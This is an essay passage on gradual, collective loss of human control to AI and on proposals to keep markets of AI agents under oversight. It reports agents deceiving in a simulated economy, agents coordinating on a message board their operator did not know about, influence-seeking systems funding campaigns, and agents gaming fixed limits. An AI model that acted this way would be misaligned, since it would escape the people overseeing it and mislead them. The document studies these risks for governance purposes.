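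AI can damage any of these. Recommendation software can lead people to replace productive goals with destructive ones, and biased facial recognition can give the police false information. Fake evidence can cause people to lose control through lack of capacity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a court's experts can check 200 exhibits a week and lawyers submit 150. If cheap AI-generated fakes raise the number submitted to 600, the experts can check only a third of them, and the court can no longer reliably find out who is telling the truth. The court has then lost control of its verdicts without any AI gaining control of them, and every AI involved may have done exactly what its user asked.

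This supports an important part of the collective worry by showing that people can lose control of an institution without an AI system seizing it. Chin and colleagues also ask who has lost control, and at what level. A litigant with a weak case may benefit from the same fakes that overwhelm the court. Similarly, humanity as a whole might lose control of how the economy develops while some individuals still get everything they want from it.

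The drawback of this definition is that it covers very minor cases. One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. They accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time, so we learn little from another case about whether the loss is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The broad definition is more useful for spotting trouble early, and the strict one for judging how serious it is.

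### Would aligning every system be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. For example, AI systems that help a company lobby against limits on automation may be doing exactly what their designers wanted.

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees, arguing that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge rather than with all of humanity powerless. Its author can imagine everyone losing power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

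The post argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people can keep making more of them until the wages barely cover the cost of running them, or a government can tax the wages. The author expects people with money to decide what culture gets made, even if AI makes nearly all of it. The author also expects people who consume harmful things to visibly do badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. Finally, the post argues that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI systems to warn them if they were about to lose control.

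The author also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Nearly aligned systems would help researchers align the next ones better, while badly misaligned systems would sabotage the work, which is the same worry as losing control of a single system. The author concedes that misalignment might last if systems neither sabotaged the research nor put real effort into it, and considers this one of the cases in which gradual disempowerment is a useful idea.

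These arguments show much more convincingly that somebody would keep power than that most people would. The author agrees that wages would disappear and that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on. Under the prediction about culture, people could also suffer for a long time before others learn from their example. Like Christiano's earlier objection about aligned companies, these arguments depend on owners being able to enforce their rights.

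The two sides also mean different things by alignment. An app that keeps teenagers awake until three in the morning may be perfectly aligned with its designers' intentions. The post focuses more on truthful AI that acts in its user's interests. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that the first kind of alignment is insufficient, the second might be enough.

### A loyal adviser for everyone

Suppose everyone on Earth has an AI adviser that is truthful, completely loyal to them and as capable as any other AI. If an economy or a culture starts to slip out of human control, the advisers explain what is happening. They can also negotiate with one another on behalf of billions of people and check whether everyone keeps to the agreements. Could people then coordinate to regain control?

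Good advice alone would not save the ten companies in the earlier illustration. Each was 8 better off if it automated, whatever the others did, and a loyal adviser would have to say so. But the post's author points out that leaders would face this kind of choice again and again, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the companies agree not to automate, and all of them will automate from next year if anyone breaks the agreement. A company that breaks it gains 8 this year and loses 10 in every later year. If each year's profit is worth a fraction *d* of the previous year's to the company, keeping the agreement pays when

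10*d*/(1 − *d*) > 8

This is true for any *d* above about 0.44, so even a company that cared only half as much about next year as about this year would keep its word.

That is encouraging, but it assumes that the others can detect a breach and still retaliate. Loyal advisers would help with detection, but they could do little about retaliation if the first company to automate took all the customers within a year and drove the rest out of business. A race between countries to build a decisive weapon might have the same problem, since the loser would have no later chance to punish the winner.

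Governments have had good advice about shared dangers before, with mixed results. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did. Scientists were also warning about greenhouse gases by then, yet emissions are now far higher. A small number of manufacturers made the ozone-destroying chemicals and could switch to substitutes, whereas almost everybody burned fossil fuels. Building the most advanced AI is more like the ozone problem, because only a few companies and countries can do it. Deciding how far to rely on AI is more like the greenhouse gas problem, because nearly every company and government office would have to take part.

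Conflicting interests are a bigger obstacle than ignorance. A factory owner's AI adviser will help to protect his automated factories. A lorry driver who has lost his job to AI has an equally loyal adviser, but he has much less to bargain with. His adviser could organise a strike of every driver in the country, but it would achieve nothing if the lorries drove themselves. Organising voters would work better, provided that elections still decided who governs. The advisers would therefore do the most good if people acted on their warnings while employers still needed people's work and governments still needed their votes.

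People might also stop wanting the truth. The post's author, trying to make the strongest case against their own view, imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models for customers. Customers increasingly choose AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks of what they are doing. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer companies and use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. The thought experiment rules this out by giving everyone a truthful adviser at the start. But loyalty may not require an adviser to refuse when someone asks it to be less gloomy.

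It is hard to see how everyone could lose control in a world of loyal advisers. The most powerful people would have to keep ignoring clear warnings about their own fate, or be caught in a race that none of them could safely leave. But most people could easily lose out, because no adviser can give its owner bargaining power that the owner doesn't have. So the post makes the better case about humanity as a whole, while Kulveit and colleagues are right that aligning each system would not protect everybody. A jobless driver may not care whether he has lost his influence to an impersonal economy or to the people who own it, although the owners could still change their minds.

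One way to avoid bargaining between billions of advisers would be to put a single well-aligned system in charge. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) accepts that groups of interacting systems suffer from coordination failures, but warns that a lone system would be a single point of failure. If its alignment were subtly wrong, no competitor or independent check would limit the damage.

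### Where the two worries merge

A collective could become the powerful system that the single-system argument describes. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One would ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combine the results.

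They expect this partly because the best models are too expensive for most jobs, which gives businesses an incentive to combine cheaper, specialised ones. Shared communication standards make that easier. A patchwork might become general gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for distributing the work. There might be no clear moment when this happens, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. People might do some of the specialised jobs while the agents set the objectives.

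One of their reasons for expecting a patchwork has weakened. They wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. METR has since put the figure for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The more a single model can do, the fewer gaps there are for a patchwork to fill. But the argument about cost still applies, because using a very capable model for simple work may be wasteful.

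*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it informally describes as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. It discusses four routes from AGI to ASI: building larger systems, finding a new approach to AI, combining many agents into large collectives, and using AI to improve AI. These could happen at the same time.

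Such collectives might become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient software together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. If that continued for ten years, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of a model that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. The researchers stress that growth could slow down much sooner.

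If its members were organised like those of a company, such a collective might be an agent with its own reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down, though size alone wouldn't make it one. Researchers would then have to ask whether the whole collective was aligned, even if they had already tested every member.

The two worries can also overlap when a single misaligned system works through a market or a political movement. The influence-seeking systems in *What failure looks like* sell useful services, give sensible advice and try to make people happy, and Christiano expected many humans to sympathise with them. Such a system might earn money through ordinary trade and use it to support a campaign for AI rights. The campaigners could be sincere, and outsiders could not tell their movement from any other. If the campaign began to demand independent inspections of data centres, an investigator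 might learn more from how its donors responded. A sincere donor might welcome the demand, but a system with something to hide would probably move its money elsewhere.

A market could even create such a system. Christiano pointed out that influence-seekers could be selected across an economy as well as during training, as engineers keep adjusting automated companies and copying whichever ones do best. A company that sought influence for its own sake might do very well, and its rivals would copy it without knowing why it succeeded.

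## Proposals for keeping collective processes under human control

A court could close down an influence-seeking company, but rivals that had copied it would still be in business. Many proposals therefore target the conditions in which companies and AI systems operate. Some would change the rules of the market. Others would set up courts and registers for AI agents, reserve decisions and income for people, or measure how much influence people still have.

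### Making harmful choices unprofitable

Critch's case for changing how agents interact leads to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it. For example, two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses the first piece. The child who cuts does so evenly out of self-interest, so nobody has to make that child less greedy.

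A tax could do something similar for the ten companies in the earlier illustration. Each company that automated saved 10 but cost all ten companies 2 each, and it ignored the 18 lost by the other nine. If the government charges 18 for automating, the company's gain of 8 becomes a loss of 10, so it keeps its workers. A better machine that saved 25 would still be worth installing, because the company would gain 25 − 2 − 18 = 5. The ten companies together would also gain 25 − 20 = 5 before tax. In the earlier notation, the right tax is *ℓ* − *ℓ*/*N*.

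The government would have to estimate the lost sales correctly, which is difficult. The tax would also save few jobs if AI became very cheap, because companies would pay it and automate anyway. The government could then give the revenue to the people who had lost their jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues propose similar charges for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. A fee that rose with the amount of duplication would make that agent's owner pay for the damage. They also suggest a tiny charge on every interaction to discourage agents from flooding each other with offers.

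Under one proposal, AI agents would leave a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit has to be larger when cheating is hard to detect. If cheating earns 100 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed 500 for the average penalty to outweigh the gain. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would also need a registered identity linked to a legal owner, so that a cheat couldn't come back under a new name.

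If activity became dangerously fast or concentrated, automatic rules would first raise charges for the agents involved and, if necessary, pause the whole market until someone found the cause. The five-second trading pause that helped end the 2010 crash is evidence for this kind of rule. But that crash lasted minutes, and a slow loss of human influence may never trigger such a rule.

Information and timing may matter as much as money. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market in which agents follow the first few bets and ignore minority views. The platform could delay publishing everyone's combined positions or reward agents for bringing different information. The pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues offer some support for this approach, since agents returned to competitive prices when they saw only a summary and changed their strategy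 less often. But the two set-ups differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents might be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because overseers can see transactions more easily than they can interpret a machine's reasoning. This works only if the agents deal with each other where overseers can see them, but OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board that the company didn't know existed.

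An agent market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and harm can escape through every connection to that world. People could check important actions before they take effect, but the agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, though they admit that nobody can always estimate the risks of a complicated task in advance. They expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they would keep the limits secret and change them. That would make cheating harder, but it would also make it harder for an honest owner to challenge an unfair decision.

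One proposal combines four layers of safeguards, because each can fail: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer missed one danger in ten and their failures were unrelated, one danger in 10,000 would get past all four. But if all four layers relied on the same AI model, the figure could be closer to one in ten. Many of the proposed measures don't yet exist in a working form.

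### Institutions for AI agents

Someone has to set fees and deposits and settle disputes. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which the same AI agent plans a job, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would divide these powers among three bodies, much as a constitution separates parliament, government and courts. One would set the terms of a job, another would do the work, and a third would check the result before anyone could use it.

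Ruan argues that such institutions are needed partly on the evidence of a simulated economy called La Serenissima. During crises, 31.4 per cent of its agents behaved deceptively, though nobody had rewarded deception directly. The deceptive agents accumulated wealth 234 per cent faster than honest ones. If deception is that profitable, institutions have to make it less so. It is unknown whether Ruan's institutions would do this, because the main demonstration is a worked example of an international payment system on paper.

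Ruan acknowledges that, under this design, every agent could pass its own check while the group had abilities or effects that none of the checks covered. For future work, Ruan proposes looking for suspicious patterns in what the whole group does, such as synchronised price changes. Overseers could then give the group's members different jobs, split up their capabilities or limit how often they interact.

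Checking each agent separately isn't enough, as an example in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* shows. In a public experiment, one agent imagined that a contact list existed and asked a second agent to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied it should contain 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that somebody had damaged a real list. They dropped their work to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been one. An audit of any one agent might have found a sensible response to the file it saw.

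*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the order in which agents spoke substantially altered the group's decision, although the models and instructions stayed the same. An auditor would therefore have to test how the agents are arranged as well as the agents themselves, and test again whenever someone changed the arrangement.

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) tried to work out which institutions a society of AI agents would need. Ruan started from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divided each of these tasks into four to get 16 institutions, then divided each institution into four to get 64 functions. At most 19 per cent of these functions, or about 12, existed around OpenClaw, open-source software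 for running AI agents. There were marketplaces and technical tools, but almost no active governance and nothing to coordinate the parts.

A low score shows only that OpenClaw lacks what is on Ruan's list. Parsons' theory also assumes that societies tend to hold together, whereas deceptive agents may treat institutions as obstacles. Ruan accepts this criticism and says the theory specifies which institutions to build but doesn't predict that agents will obey them. Both papers are preprints, and Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose platform underlies the design in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. A checklist could still be useful to someone who distrusts that platform, since it might reveal a missing appeals process before anyone needs one.

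Institutions are part of the agents' environment, which also includes their shared files, tools and messages. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making each model well-behaved isn't enough, because as agents begin to collaborate, safety will depend on the environment they share. DeepMind's agents, for example, might have cheated less if their shared library had set disputed proofs aside for review. But the models matter too, as the mind-virus experiment showed.

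### What existing guidance and law cover

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, maps what organisations can do. It prescribes nothing and makes no policy recommendations. Its options depend on how much authority the interacting agents share:

- A company that runs all the agents can inspect and stop any of them. It can also make them exchange standard forms instead of free text, use a mixture of models, and save earlier states to return to after a mistake.
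- Companies whose agents share a marketplace need common rules for testing, disputes and monitoring. The government's summary compares this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries accept a shared framework.
- On the open internet, nobody can impose common rules on every agent. A company can limit what its own agents do, or let them deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

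Many of the controls needed for AI agents on the open internet do not exist yet. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, although Let's Encrypt, a free service, solved a similar problem for secure websites. Reputation scores won't help much if one agent can rate itself under many names. If a failure spread across several platforms, no operator could stop it alone, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* found that no standards body had brought the operators together to fix this. It also found that few organisations had deliberately connected many agents, so there may still be time to build these controls before companies come to depend on systems that lack them.

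Laws for advanced AI have tended to focus on models. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* criticizes the European Union's AI Act for this. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The article compares this approach with bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators examined individual banks and missed dangers in the system as a whole. It adds that liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and can't easily handle a harm with thousands of small causes.

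The complaint is fair but a little too broad. The AI Act's introductory text mentions models that copy themselves, and older laws cover some group behaviour. Since January 2026, for example, California has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The ban probably wouldn't cover separate pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement. Ruan compared five public frameworks, including the AI Act, an American standards initiative for AI agents and Singapore's voluntary guidance on them. In Ruan's view, the frameworks suit agents working within one organisation, but even together they would not provide the institutions that agents need when they interact across the internet.

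A blunter proposal is to outlaw large swarms. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while the roughly 1,200 on OpenAI's message board could form about 719,000, so nobody could have watched every exchange. But a company could get around a limit of ten by running hundreds of groups of nine that leave each other messages. A law would have to define a swarm by whether its members can influence one another, which is harder to check than the number of agents.

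### Keeping people necessary or entitled

Even a well-run market might not serve people who had nothing to sell. Governments could keep people necessary by reserving certain jobs and decisions for humans. They could also give people income and votes that don't depend on their being useful.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid most residents a yearly dividend from a public investment fund built on oil income, and a fund that owned shares in AI companies could do the same. But politicians can cut such a dividend. Alaska's governor cut it roughly in half in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against politicians who supported the cut, whereas people without an effective vote would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the fund. If citizens also controlled the fund's shareholder votes, they would have some influence over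 what the AI companies did as well as an income from them.

Company law already reserves some positions for people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every company director must be a human being, and a British company needs at least one human director. But people have long worked as nominee directors, who sign what somebody else has decided. An AI-run company could satisfy the law the same way unless its directors had the time, information and legal duty to make their own decisions.

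Requiring a person to approve every decision has a similar problem. An official approving 960 decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, and the annotation experiment suggests that many officials would let mistakes through. Reviewing a random sample may work better. If 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, a careful review of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. People whose cases fell outside the sample would still need a right to appeal to a person.

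Reserving jobs for humans also keeps people in place who can leak, resign or refuse an order. But it costs money whenever a machine could do the work more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more profit it costs them. They suggest taxing income from AI and using some of the money to subsidise human participation. This would ease the pressure on employers, but the jobs would then depend on continued political support, as Alaska's dividend does.

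### Measuring human influence

Politicians are unlikely to pay for such protections without evidence that people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues proposed most of the indicators below. Each could mislead:

| Indicator | What a change might reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | The economy needs people's work less | People might still have influence as owners or voters |
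| Spending by AI systems without supervision | AI is deciding what the economy produces | A person might approve every payment without reading it |
| Share of popular culture that people create | AI is shaping what people believe and value | Human creators might be writing for AI readers |
| Length and complexity of laws | People can't understand the law without AI | Many laws were complicated long before AI |
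| How often votes and consultations change policy | The government is listening less | A government might change its policy before people vote |

They also want statisticians to record AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. Ordinary statistics would show money moving from wages to profits, but not whether people or machines were deciding how to use it.

Once an indicator affects taxes or licences, companies have a reason to improve the number without changing anything else. If the law rewards human decisions, a company can pay someone to approve recommendations without reviewing them. A regulator could test whether that person has any influence by planting errors. For example, it could secretly add 100 clearly wrong recommendations to the ones an official reviews. The review has substantial influence if the official stops 90 of them, and very little if the official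 stops only five. This applies to human control the idea behind Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, which is to change one thing and see whether the result changes.

To monitor networks of agents, Tomašev and colleagues would map which agents exchange messages, work and resources, then look for stable groups whose abilities are growing quickly. This could give early warning of a patchwork AGI, but a group that fits this description may be harmless. If 10 of a market's 10,000 groups were dangerous, a test that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Investigators would need to examine each alarm before closing a group down, or most of the groups they closed would be harmless.

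Such a test also requires somebody who can see the whole network. A marketplace owner can monitor its own customers, but nobody can monitor all of the open internet. Companies could share data about incidents and suspicious behaviour, though that would expose business secrets and perhaps private information about the people their agents serve. Agents may also develop shorthand that people can't read, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

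### Competition from places without the rules

A country that taxes automation or restricts agent swarms may lose business to one that doesn't. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. A company barred from using such swarms might fall well behind its competitors. This objection is weaker against a rule that only requires companies to register their agents, which would hinder them much less.

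Governments can also make meeting a safety rule a condition of selling in their country. Suppose a company's worldwide business is worth 100, and meeting the rule costs it 5. If a country with a tenth of that business sets this condition, the company keeps 95 if it complies and 90 if it refuses. In this example, any country with more than 5 per cent of the business could make compliance worthwhile.

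A group of companies that refuse to deal with outsiders is much harder to start. If members accounted for a tenth of the business, a company that joined would keep only 10 out of 100 and pay 5 for compliance, while one that stayed outside would keep 90. Joining would be more profitable only once members made up more than 52.5 per cent of the business.

The Montreal Protocol used trade in this way by restricting its members' trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. But a company might follow a rule only in the country that imposed it, which would protect that country's customers without slowing a global race. Control over access to customers also gives governments no leverage over companies that don't need human customers, such as those in the later stages of Critch's story, and it wouldn't restrain armies. Those cases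 would require agreements between governments, with some way to verify compliance.

### Who would control the controllers

Many of these proposals would give someone the power to identify every agent, watch its dealings, freeze its money and stop a market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture these controls and turn them off or use them as a weapon. A captured control system would itself be an unaccountable collective, which is what the proposals are meant to prevent.

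Ruan's design shows how hard this problem is. It has more than sixty governing bodies, many of which oversee one another, yet Ruan admits that persistent lobbying or collusion could still corrupt them. A board of people is supposed to provide the final oversight, but Ruan has yet to define the limits of its authority or who could overrule it. Ruan aims to keep the governing bodies' costs below 5 per cent of the value of transactions for a single company and 12 per cent for the largest networks. If fees on the agents' trades covered those costs, the bodies could keep working without funding from a parliament. If they also had AI staff, they would be close to self-sustaining in the way that worries people about automated companies.

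Tomašev and colleagues want several independent overseers, so that capturing one isn't enough. A legislature could also control the overseers' budgets, require human staff in senior positions and make the overseers' powers expire unless it renewed them. Owners could appeal to the courts if an overseer stopped their agents. The 2010 pause was a modest use of such power, because it applied to one market and ended automatically after five seconds. Such narrow powers would be hard to abuse, but they could do little about companies and governments that gradually stopped needing people. A tax on automation or a public fund would suit that problem better, and an elected government can adopt either without giving anyone the power to switch off the whole economy.
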